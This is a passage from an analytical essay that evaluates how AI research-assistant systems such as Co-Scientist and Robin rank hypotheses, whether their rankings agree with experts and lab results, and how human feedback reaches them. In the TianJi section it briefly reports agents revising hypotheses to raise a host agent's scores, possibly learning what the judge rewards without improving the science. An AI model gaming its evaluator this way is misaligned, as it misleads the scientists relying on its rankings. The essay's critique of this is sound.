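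|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge that prefers whichever hypothesis is better on more criteria can produce a cycle of preferences. It might choose A over B for novelty and plausibility, B over C for novelty and feasibility, and C over A for plausibility and feasibility. Adding up the scores on the three criteria with fixed weights would prevent such cycles.

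With Elo ratings and *K* at 32, this cycle gives the following results:

| After | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| A beats B | 1216 | 1184 | 1200 |
| B beats C | 1216 | 1200.74 | 1183.26 |
| C beats A | 1198.50 | 1200.74 | 1200.77 |

C finishes first, by about 0.03 points, only because its win came last. If the matches had been in another order, A or B could have led. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model does not depend on match order and gives all three the same strength, since each has one win and one loss.

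Ranking three hypotheses in a cycle as tied is reasonable, but it makes them look the same as three that the judge found equally good. A scientist would want to treat the two cases differently, because a cycle shows that the order depends on how much each criterion counts, which the scientist could decide. Software could search the results for cycles and report them along with the ranking.

Robin's comparisons would rarely reveal a cycle among a large number of hypotheses. With 30 hypotheses, the chance that its random sample includes all three pairs from a given trio is about one in three. With 100, it is about one in 4,500. If A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, but the sample omits the last pair, the results suggest a clear order of A, B, C. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ratings have limitations, citing a study that discusses cycles, but still consider the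 ratings "a good proxy for relative ranking".

### Near-duplicates

Neither rating method detects when two hypotheses are the same idea. If a strong proposal appears in three slightly different versions, each will beat most of its rivals, and all three can rank near the top. Even if the ratings are accurate, a scientist who reads the top ten proposals then sees only eight distinct ideas.

This happened in Robin's published output, where Ghareeb and colleagues list ten candidates for each of ten further diseases. For sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, SS-31 is fourth and elamipretide is eighth, but these are two names for the same compound. Both names also appear in the list for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited disease of the nervous system, in fifth and sixth place. In the glaucoma list, five of the ten drugs, including the first three, block the same enzyme, rho kinase. A laboratory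 might have good reason to compare these five different drugs, but they largely test one idea.

Duplicates can also change the order of other hypotheses if the results contain a cycle. Suppose B in the cycle above appears in three versions, and every pair is compared once. A beats all three versions of B and loses to C, for three wins and one loss. C beats A but loses to all three versions of B, for one win and three losses. A now ranks well above C, although C won their match and neither hypothesis has changed.

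Co-Scientist is especially likely to produce near-duplicates because its Evolution agent keeps writing new versions of the top-ranked hypotheses. The software can use the Proximity agent's graph to remove duplicates and show the scientist a varied selection. Robin's prompt calls for distinct candidates, but Robin still listed one compound under two names. A chemist could have spotted the repetition in seconds, and checking a database of drug synonyms could have caught it before the tournament.

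### Systems that use scores

Some systems rely on numerical scores despite the problems with them. *TianJi An autonomous AI meteorologist for discovering physical mechanisms in atmospheric science* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several researcher agents propose hypotheses and criticise one another's. After each round, a host agent scores every hypothesis on how scientific, reasonable, novel and effective it is. The researcher agents use the scores to revise their proposals, and a chief scientist agent picks the final hypothesis.

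In one test, three researcher agents debated for six rounds why typhoons sometimes change course abruptly. One agent's score rose from 33 to 38, and all three agents' scores levelled off near the maximum from the third round onwards. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong proof that the debate reached a high-quality consensus. But the agents could see the scores and were revising their hypotheses to raise them, so they may have learned mainly what the host agent rewards. With all three hypotheses close to full marks, the scores also give the chief scientist agent little basis for choosing between them. A pairwise tournament would still have ranked them, though perhaps on trivial grounds.

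One clear advantage of scores over comparisons is that they can show that every hypothesis is poor. If no hypothesis scores above 3 out of 10, a researcher knows to rewrite the goal, whereas a tournament would still produce a winner with a high rating.

In EvoSci, a system for generating research ideas, a reviewer agent scores each idea during the search on qualities such as novelty and feasibility, explains the scores and suggests improvements, which guide the next round. To evaluate the finished ideas, Xiong and colleagues ran a separate tournament with five rounds of pairwise comparisons. They prompted the judge with the premise that a leading AI conference had accepted one idea in each pair and rejected the other. Every idea started with one point and gained another for each win. This method is much simpler than Elo, but it allows only six totals, so many ideas in a large pool will tie.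 It also counts a win over a weak idea as much as a win over a strong one.

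## Whether the rankings agree with experts and experiments

A tournament ranks hypotheses even if its judge can't tell good ones from bad. A high rank is useful only if it predicts that the answer is correct, that an expert would prefer it, or that an experiment will support it. A ranking that predicts one of these may not predict the others. A specialist may like a proposal that fails in the laboratory, and a model that picks the right answers in an exam may be no help with unsolved questions.

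### Questions with known answers

Gottweis and colleagues compared the Elo ratings of answers with whether they were correct, using the hardest part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They entered each question as a research goal, so Co-Scientist produced a range of answers and ranked them in its usual way. They then grouped the answers to all the questions into 50-point Elo bands and calculated the share of correct answers in each band.

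Answers with higher ratings were correct more often. This could simply be because more of the highly rated answers were to easier questions. To account for this, the team had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times on its own and used its success rate to measure the question's difficulty. They also compared answers to the same question by rank, and the higher-ranked answers were again more accurate on average.

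Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 percent of the questions. This figure measures the whole system and is only weak evidence that the ranking works, because a random pick would do nearly as well if three quarters of the answers to every question were correct. The rise in accuracy from low-rated to high-rated answers is better evidence.

Even so, GPQA is a weak stand-in for research. Existing knowledge is enough to answer each question, so a careful argument can rule out the wrong options. But whether a drug kills a certain kind of leukaemia cell may depend on something nobody has measured, which language models cannot discover by debating. Each GPQA question also has exactly one right option, whereas several hypotheses about a disease may be true, or none.

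Gottweis and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. They tested how well the Reflection agent's review scores separate correct ideas from incorrect ones, using GPQA and the recent biology papers from their novelty test. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct idea scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random guesses.

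| Review | GPQA questions | Recent biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.629 | 0.521 |
| Full review with guidance from the Meta-review agent | 0.634 | 0.597 |

On the biology papers, the ordinary full review did barely better than chance. This result is for review scores, not Elo ratings, and a debate may use information in a review that the score leaves out. But the Ranking agent relies partly on these reviews, and they were least informative on the task that most resembles real research.

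### Ratings that rise during a run

Gottweis and colleagues also tracked Elo ratings during runs on 203 research goals, most of them biomedical. They divided the hypotheses from each run into ten groups by when the software generated them, then recorded the best rating in each group and the average of its ten highest ratings. Both figures rose during the runs, which the team takes as a sign that more computation produces better hypotheses.

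The trend shows that Co-Scientist's judge rates later hypotheses higher. It doesn't show that they are better, because the software used that judge's verdicts to guide how it wrote them. If the judge favored long lists of molecular pathways regardless of their scientific value, hypotheses with such lists would win, later hypotheses would contain more of them, and the ratings would rise even if the science didn't improve. A similar bias may explain why the tournament strongly favored rewritten answers on GPQA.

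For the 15 goals that specialists wrote, Gottweis and colleagues entered the specialists' "best guess" answers in a tournament with hypotheses from Co-Scientist and five other models. Co-Scientist eventually had higher ratings than the specialists, but this comparison has the same problem, because Co-Scientist's own rating system decided the matches.

The team then had four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, rank the output of Co-Scientist and three rivals on those goals. All four preferred Co-Scientist's output, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's bias. They could still share a bias toward detailed, polished proposals, which repeated rewriting tends to produce.

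### What the experts preferred

The specialists who had written 11 of the 15 goals ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1 for those goals, without knowing which system had produced which output. Gottweis and colleagues report that Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top place, and the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

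The leading system's average rank of 2.36 is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random rankings. If there were no ties, the four averages must add up to 10, so the other three systems averaged about 2.55. With only 11 goals, random rankings would give at least one system an average of 2.36 or better about 98 percent of the time. The ranks are therefore compatible with the specialists having no real preference, and Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions need further studies.

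Another problem is that the specialists compared one system with another and weren't asked whether Co-Scientist's first hypothesis was better than its tenth. A larger sample wouldn't have solved this, because an expert could admire everything on a shortlist and still think the order was wrong.

Gottweis and colleagues' evaluation with cancer doctors has a similar gap. Nine specialists, in two groups, rated 78 of Co-Scientist's drug proposals on importance, rigour and feasibility. Both groups gave high ratings, and their scores were well correlated (0.745). But an oncologist had already removed the proposals that seemed implausible or unlikely to help patients, which the team acknowledges may partly explain the high ratings. The evaluation therefore can't show whether Elo would have ranked the removed proposals lowest.

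### Automated judges and thousands of scientists

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study. The team wrote to scientists about 121,640 of their preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. For each paper, a language model extracted the puzzle and its background but left out the paper's answer, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of these from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue the idea. 6,749 scientists took part, and 25,139 sets of ratings remained after the team removed careless responses.

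Bao and colleagues gave the same instructions to three automated judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models also favoured machine-written ideas. Gemini gave these an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses, a gap that the scientists' ratings do not support.

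Comparing hypotheses in pairs, as Co-Scientist and Robin do, helped only a little. The judges agreed with the scientist in 53 to 61 percent of direct comparisons, while guessing would give 50 percent. Their choices also changed when the team reworded the question without changing its logical meaning. More comparisons can average out random mistakes, but they can't correct a consistent preference that scientists don't share.

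A judge trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. On biology hypotheses it had not seen, it was right 69 percent of the time for novelty, 67 percent for probability and 62 percent for feasibility. As a rough benchmark, the team calculated that independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61 percent of the time.

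Newer models may need less help. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. The exception was soundness, which the experts also found hardest to agree on and which probably matters most for whether a hypothesis survives a test.

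Other recent results are mixed. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), automated judges agreed with two human annotators 77 percent of the time on likely impact and 72 percent on originality. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs of research reports. But Yu and colleagues' judges agreed only weakly with experts on both originality and novelty, and *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an August 2026 test in which models did little better than chance at reproducing experts' preferences between research proposals.

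The type of comparison may explain these differences as much as the choice of model. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, and judges agree more easily when some ideas are clearly weaker than others. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study rated several answers to a single puzzle from their own work. That is closer to what a tournament judge does, which is to choose between hypotheses that one system wrote for one goal.

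The judge also can't promote a hypothesis that no agent proposes. Bao and colleagues found that language models rarely propose a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. A laboratory about to spend a year on a drug combination might want an agent to argue that the combination makes no difference, and should probably ask for that in the goal.

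Bao and colleagues tested general-purpose models that each answered once, without Co-Scientist's rounds of criticism and revision. The results therefore show the problems a system like Co-Scientist has to overcome, and a full run may do better than these models did.

### Whether experts are the right standard

The scientists in the survey had their own biases. They were more willing to pursue a hypothesis if it resembled the one in their paper, even though they rated these as less novel. In the statistical model of their choices, a one-point rise in probability counted about two and a half times as much as a one-point rise in novelty. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, however highly they rated them. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have put some of them off.

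A judge trained to agree with these scientists would learn the same habits and might rank familiar, likely ideas highest for everyone. Experts can also be confidently wrong. The cf-PICI group, for example, would probably have marked down the correct hypothesis before running their experiments.

This is no reason to dismiss the experts, since they should decide how much risk to take. Their preference shows what they want to work on, but as a prediction of results, it needs to be tested like any other.

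Disagreements matter most to a scientist using one of these systems, because they can keep the hypothesis the scientist would have chosen off the shortlist. When the system ranks hypotheses as the scientist would, it only saves reading time.

### Targets tested in liver tissue

With laboratory results, no one has to decide whose opinion to trust. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared Co-Scientist's suggestions with those of Peltz, who led the liver work. Co-Scientist proposed three targets, and Peltz chose two more after reading the literature. All five are proteins that help control which genes are active.

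The team grew liver organoids, added a signalling protein that causes scarring, and treated them with drugs that block each target. The cells that make collagen, the main material of scars, carried a fluorescent label, so the team could measure scarring from images. The team also stained the cells to count them and see whether a drug was toxic.

| Target | Chosen by | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
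| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Less scarring, no toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Less scarring with all three drugs tested, no toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction in scarring, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's did. Vorinostat, the drug that blocks HDACs, is already an approved cancer treatment, so the finding could be useful in itself. But the comparison between software and scientist is very small, with five targets and only one scientist. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five targets, both would have been Co-Scientist's 30 percent of the time.

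Peltz's choices had some evidence behind them. Drugs that block EZH2 had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. Vorinostat also had some support from rodent studies, so the animal evidence favoured both vorinostat's target, which worked in human tissue, and EZH2, which didn't. Co-Scientist may have assessed that evidence better than Peltz did, or its choice may have succeeded by chance.

Gottweis and colleagues write that experts selected three top-ranked targets for the experiments. The study doesn't test Co-Scientist's ranking, because the team didn't also test targets that Co-Scientist ranked lower.

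### Ideas before and after the work

In 2025, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang examined how expert ratings of research ideas change once the research has been done. In an earlier study, experts had judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or the model. They wrote short papers on the results, and other experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed the idea.

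Ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and by the end, according to Kanke's summary, the model's advantage had disappeared. A ranking that perfectly reproduced the experts' first impressions would have favoured the model's ideas, a preference the finished work did not support. The later reviews were still opinions, but the reviewers had now seen results.

This is a problem for any tournament that finishes before the experiments start. A written proposal can leave out the difficulties that decide whether an idea succeeds, so a judge that compares only proposals may favor the one whose difficulties are least apparent.

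### Choosing experiments in AI research

More recent models do well when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same in every run, so models gain no advantage from being better at programming. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

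Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure is a ratio:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach it}}$$

If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

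The experts were still better than the models at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. No submission, from a model or a human, contained a component that was new to the literature.

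These results show that a current model can choose experiments better than strong specialists when the problem is fixed and feedback is fast. Co-Scientist's tournament has to rank hypotheses without such feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison had still been able to see their scores.

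One of their other tests is closer to what a ranking requires. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. A simple baseline is to predict the previous score again. The best models' error was about halfway between that baseline's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. These models can therefore partly predict experimental results, at least in a field where they can see a series of similar results.

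### Testing the low-ranked ideas too

A laboratory has to test some lower-ranked hypotheses to find out whether a ranking is better than chance. Suppose it tests only the top five of 100 hypotheses and three succeed. The ranking was much better than chance if only 2 percent of the other 95 would have succeeded, but if 60 percent would have, the laboratory could have expected the same result from picking five at random.

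The leukaemia trial has this gap too, since experts picked its first five drugs from the 30 top-ranked candidates. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* argues that a successful validation supports only a claim that fits the evidence. By that standard, finding that a drug kills leukaemia cells in a dish supports a claim about that drug under those conditions. To show that the software ranks drugs well, researchers would need to compare its top-ranked drugs with ones it ranked low.

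Kanke ran such a comparison in October 2026, in research on language models. Six models each read seven recent papers, once working alone and once as a team of agents. For each paper, the model or team proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank. Three models audited the results and chose the most valuable experiment in each set.

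The model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable in 38 percent of the sets, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. However, always picking the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well. The top-ranked experiments were ahead by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. In 47 percent of the sets, the top-ranked experiment was also the one the model had written first.

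The models were better at predicting which experiments would produce the predicted results. The top-ranked experiment passed its threshold in 47 percent of sets, and the bottom-ranked one in 29 percent. But the experiments most likely to pass aren't always the most informative. Models tended to write the obvious follow-ups first and rank them highly. When a fresh copy of a model judged the list, its first choice was less likely than a random pick to go beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of.

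The threshold can also decide whether an experiment counts as a success. For one paper, four sets included an experiment on whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three of the experiments had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

An important weakness of Kanke's study is that models made all the judgements of value. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test, and the auditors tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, just as the proposing models did. This shared tendency could make the rankings look better than they are. The models were also told that every experiment would run, and might have ranked them more carefully if the ranking had determined which ones ran.

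Cost is the main obstacle to a similar study in biology. Kanke spent about $15 on average to have a single agent propose five experiments and run them all. Suppose 40 percent of a system's top-ranked drugs worked in cells, compared with 20 percent of its bottom-ranked drugs. A laboratory would need to test about 80 from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and few laboratories would spend that much on drugs they expect to fail. Using existing results would be cheaper. A company that has screened several hundred drugs without publishing the data could have the software rank them all, then compare the ranking with its results.

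## Feedback while the system is working

A scientist who disagrees with the model's ranking can object before the shortlist is ready. In Co-Scientist, as Gottweis and colleagues describe it, the scientist can rewrite the goal, review a hypothesis, add a hypothesis or comment in a chat during a run. These inputs reach different parts of the software, so how much effect an objection has depends on where the scientist makes it.

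### What each input changes in Co-Scientist

Rewriting the goal affects more of the system's later work than any other feedback. Most prompt templates include the goal, so a sentence added to it should appear in nearly every later prompt. For example, if the first proposals for leukaemia all target the same protein, the scientist can add a sentence ruling that protein out. The scientist can also direct the run to a small collection of earlier papers, and the software can then favour generation methods that read them.

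However, hypotheses keep the ratings they earned under the old goal, because the published pseudocode has no step that resets ratings or replays matches. Suppose a hypothesis that needs mice has reached 1400 before the scientist rules out animal work. With *K* at 32, as in the earlier examples, it would have to lose ten matches in a row to different rivals rated 1200 before it fell to their level. Meanwhile, the Evolution agent might pick it as one of the top five and write new versions of it. After a large change of goal, a fresh run may work better.

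A scientist's review has a narrower effect, because Co-Scientist uses it to evaluate and improve the hypothesis it concerns. The comparison prompts have a blank for a review of each hypothesis, which is presumably where the scientist's comments go. If so, the prompt includes the objection whenever that hypothesis is compared with another, but not when a different hypothesis with the same flaw is compared. The prompt for simple comparisons also includes an instruction to disregard review scores, which would apply to a scientist's scores too. A score of "2 out of 10" might therefore have no effect, while a comment such as "this drug can't get into the brain" would give the judge a reason to prefer the other hypothesis.

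A hypothesis that the scientist adds enters the same tournament as the software's own, and the same model judges it, so it can lose to the ideas the scientist wanted to replace. It may even start at a disadvantage. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, automated judges rated machine-written hypotheses as much more novel than the authors' own, a preference the scientists didn't share. If the scientist's idea does well, the Evolution agent can combine it with others, but later hypotheses are unlikely to build on a low-ranked idea. A scientist who wants every hypothesis to assume a particular mechanism should write that assumption into the goal rather than rely on an added hypothesis.

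Chat is the least clearly defined input. None of the published prompt templates has a blank labelled for chat messages, although several have general blanks for instructions or notes. A comment such as "concentrate on cheap drugs" could become part of the goal or a note to the judge, or it could affect only the chat reply. If later hypotheses don't change, the scientist can add the comment to the goal.

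### Runs that don't wait for a person

The pseudocode for Co-Scientist does not pause for human input between the goal and the report. Once the goal is set, the system enters a loop in which the Supervisor agent takes a task from a queue, gives it to the right agent and adds any follow-up tasks, such as a review of a new hypothesis. When the queue is empty, the Supervisor schedules more matches, more rewriting or a summary of the criticisms so far.

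The simplified pseudocode leaves out the user interface, so the software may well read a scientist's comments between tasks. But the run doesn't wait for comments, so a scientist who is busy in the laboratory loses the chance to intervene without having chosen to.

It is hard to tell how much scientists used these inputs in the published laboratory work. Gottweis and colleagues write that experts guided Co-Scientist in all three of their biomedical studies, but they report the time spent only at the beginning and the end. For the leukaemia work, a clinician spent less than an hour on the prompt, and the final review and selection took about three hours. Peltz's team used a single prompt for liver fibrosis.

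The team deliberately gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback in the search that produced KIRA6. One of the three drugs they tested from that search worked, compared with three of five from the earlier search. The lack of feedback doesn't necessarily explain the difference, because the KIRA6 search was also for drugs with no earlier evidence behind them, which are harder to find.

Kosmos offers even fewer chances for feedback. In the workflow that Mitchener and colleagues describe, the scientist gives no input between starting a run and receiving its reports. If Kosmos leaves a useful column of the data out of its analysis, the scientist may learn this only from the reports and would have to start another run to correct it.

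Reviewing the findings earlier could be worthwhile. Academic groups assessed what Kosmos had found after 5, 10 and 20 cycles and estimated how long the same work would have taken them. Their estimate for cycle 5 was about half their estimate for cycle 20. A scientist who paused the run at cycle 5 would therefore have plenty to react to, and the system would have 15 cycles left to act on the correction.

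### Feedback that the agents give each other

Most of the feedback in a Co-Scientist run comes from the software. The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and tournament debates and summarises the criticisms that recur. The software then adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round, which changes how they behave without retraining the underlying model.

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate this with a search for an existing drug that might treat ALS. Suppose 90 percent of the reviews include the concern that a proposed drug may not pass from the blood into the brain. The summary would then include a reminder for the Reflection agent to check this in every later review. The Generation agent uses the summary more selectively, so that new hypotheses aren't just answers to the last round of criticism.

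The Meta-review agent therefore has a wider reach than a scientist who reviews one hypothesis. The scientist's point might reach the other agents through the summary, but the template directs the Meta-review agent to recurring criticisms and common issues, so a point that one person makes once among many automated reviews could easily be left out. This is especially a problem when the scientist knows something unpublished, such as that a compound breaks down within an hour in the laboratory's usual solution. No agent can find that in the literature, so no automated review will repeat it.

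The KIRA6 output shows how feedback between agents can fall short even when the criticism is sound. The proposal ends with a note that its more diverse set of cell lines, among other changes, addresses feedback on the previous version. The review of the new version still includes the objection that testing focuses mainly on MOLM-13, the line that later proved least sensitive to the drug. The revision added other cell lines to the experimental plan but kept MOLM-13 at the centre of the hypothesis. A scientist who read the exchange could have resolved this by adding one sentence to the goal to request a drug that should work across several types of the leukaemia.

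### Experts' guesses as starting points

Gottweis and colleagues also tested Co-Scientist on people's ideas. They had its agents criticise and rewrite the experts' "best guess" answers to the 15 detailed research goals, alongside the hypotheses Co-Scientist had generated itself.

The Elo ratings of the refined guesses rose during the run. They were at first similar to the ratings of Co-Scientist's own hypotheses, then overtook them. The experts' unrefined guesses had ended up below Co-Scientist's hypotheses, so by the system's own measure, the guesses were more useful as starting points than as final answers.

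If this result holds, scientists can steer the system effectively by adding a hypothesis, because the top of the ranking would have been different without the expert's contribution. But the ratings again came from Co-Scientist's own judge, and Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary. The judge seems to rate rewritten text higher, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the agents rewrote both sets of hypotheses.

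The experts' guesses may have helped because they contained real insight, or only because they differed from what Gemini would write. The team could have tested this by entering guesses from another language model and refining them in the same way. If those had done equally well, the benefit would have come from variety, not expertise.

The ratings also don't measure how much of each expert's idea remained. After several rounds of rewriting, a hypothesis might keep the protein that the expert named but replace the mechanism. The expert might consider this an improvement or a different idea. It would have been useful to have the experts who wrote the guesses compare the original and refined versions blind.

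### A person at every checkpoint

Other systems stop for human feedback as they work. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for machine-learning research that takes a person's idea and carries it through a literature review, experiments and a written report. The system can run autonomously, but in co-pilot mode it pauses after each subtask so that a person can approve the work or send it back with notes. If the literature review has missed an important paper, for instance, the person can ask for another attempt that includes it.

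To compare the modes, the team had Agent Laboratory write 15 papers autonomously, on five questions with three OpenAI models. Researchers then used co-pilot mode to produce one paper on a topic of their own and one on a topic from the set of five. This mode used the o1-mini model for everything except the literature review. Outside reviewers scored the papers on scales from a leading machine-learning conference:

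| Measure | Autonomous, average of three models | Autonomous, o1-mini | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Soundness, out of 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution, out of 4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.13 |

The feedback seems to have made the research better executed but no more important. This makes sense because the person had chosen the idea before the first checkpoint. Someone reviewing a data-preparation step can catch mistakes but is unlikely to make a dull question interesting. Even with feedback, the papers scored well below 5.85, the average for papers the conference accepted.

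The study was small. The co-pilot averages for each type of topic are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests that only about four researchers took part. The better scores might also come from the extra attempts rather than the advice, because the software gets both when a person rejects a subtask. A fairer test would let the autonomous version repeat the same subtasks without advice.

The people who gave the feedback were less satisfied than the scores suggest. They rated the experiments in their own papers at 2.38 out of 5, while readers of the autonomous o1-mini papers rated the experiments in those papers at 3.2. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. The two groups were probably also judging different things, since readers of the autonomous papers saw only what the software produced,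 while the researchers who gave feedback could compare it with what they had asked for.

Some participants wanted a better way to inspect intermediate results. This matters for any system with checkpoints, because people can correct only the errors they can see. If a summary omits that an experiment failed for a technical reason, the person reviewing it may approve the result and pass the error to the next stage.

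Agent Laboratory can also give itself feedback. Three reviewer agents score the draft paper, and another agent decides whether to finish or return to an earlier subtask. But the automated reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.8 from human reviewers. An agent that relies on such generous scores may finish a paper that a person would have sent back. Still, researchers can easily skip the human checkpoints. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a later project built on Agent Laboratory, recommends co-pilot mode to improve quality but used autonomous mode for all its own experiments.

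### One percent of the words

The human researcher regularly takes part in meetings in the Virtual Lab, the Stanford system whose agents each have a scientific speciality. The project's documentation, *Virtual Lab*, describes team meetings, where the agents discuss an agenda the researcher sets, and individual meetings, where the researcher can work with one agent on a specific task.

The developers used it to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents produced 92 designs, two of which bound to recent variants in laboratory tests. Humans offered guidance at key moments but wrote only about 1 percent of the words in the conversations, according to *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, an article from CZ Biohub, which helped develop the system.

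As with the complexity theorist's write-up, a person can direct the work while writing only a small share of the words. In a 10,000-word conversation, 1 percent is 100 words, which is enough for several agendas. Suppose the person writes an agenda telling the team to choose which known nanobodies to modify. The agents may then discuss the choice at length without considering a design from scratch, and that one line will have ruled out more options than their whole discussion.

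Accounts differ on how much of the agenda came from people. Stanford University (2025) reports that the human gives a challenge to a principal investigator agent, which "takes it from there". A commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, also says this agent sets agendas. The human may pose the main question for a meeting while the agent divides it into topics. If the agent also chose most of the questions, the human had much less influence than the documentation suggests.

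The Virtual Lab keeps transcripts that the human team can read, so human steering is easier to study there than it would be from Co-Scientist's usage logs. An observer could compare the agents' plans before and after each human remark. This would not be a controlled test, since the agents might have changed their plans anyway. A stronger test would be to restart the meeting from the same point several times, with and without the remark, and compare the designs.

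### Laboratory results that change the next proposals

Experimental results can give the software information that nobody had when the run began. The review *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* distinguishes refinement through agents' feedback from refinement through new data, and uses Robin as an example of refinement through new data.

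After an experiment, a scientist uploads the data to Robin and names the type of analysis. Robin's Finch agent can then analyse the same data ten times independently, because reasonable analysts make different choices, such as which damaged cells to exclude. Robin can combine these analyses into a consensus. It can also suggest follow-up experiments as well as more drugs.

Ghareeb and colleagues describe how this worked for macular degeneration. One of the first drugs they tested was Y-27632, which blocks rho kinase and increased the cells' ability to swallow material. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells. Finch found that the gene *ABCA1*, which helps cells pump out fats, had become about three times as active. Robin also proposed more drugs, and the laboratory tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already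 use for glaucoma.

The first results appear to have led Robin to propose more drugs of the same type. But the team doesn't report a second round run without those results, so Robin might have suggested ripasudil anyway. Rerunning the proposal stage without the results would show how much they changed the list, and would need no laboratory work.

People also influenced the feedback through the way they ran the experiment. Robin had suggested giving the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they naturally take up, but the laboratory used fluorescent beads because those were available. A drug that helps cells recognise real fragments might have no effect on their uptake of beads, in which case Robin would treat it as a failure and propose other drugs. A choice made for convenience can therefore steer later proposals unintentionally.

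The analysis can have a similar effect. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses suggest that the drug works, but a 7.5-fold increase is a much stronger reason to focus the next round of testing on rho kinase inhibitors. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on prompts from experts in the field. A scientist who writes or checks the analysis prompt can therefore affect what Robin concludes, and so what it proposes next.

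Co-Scientist has no such built-in loop, but it can search a private collection of papers and experimental data that a scientist provides. A laboratory could add its results to that collection before the next run, including failed experiments, which journals seldom publish.

### How long feedback lasts

Feedback can affect one hypothesis, the rest of a run, or every run that follows:

| Feedback | What it changes | How long the effect lasts |
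|---|---|---|
| A scientist's review in Co-Scientist | One hypothesis, and perhaps versions based on it | The rest of the run |
| A scientist's own hypothesis | The candidates in the tournament | The rest of the run |
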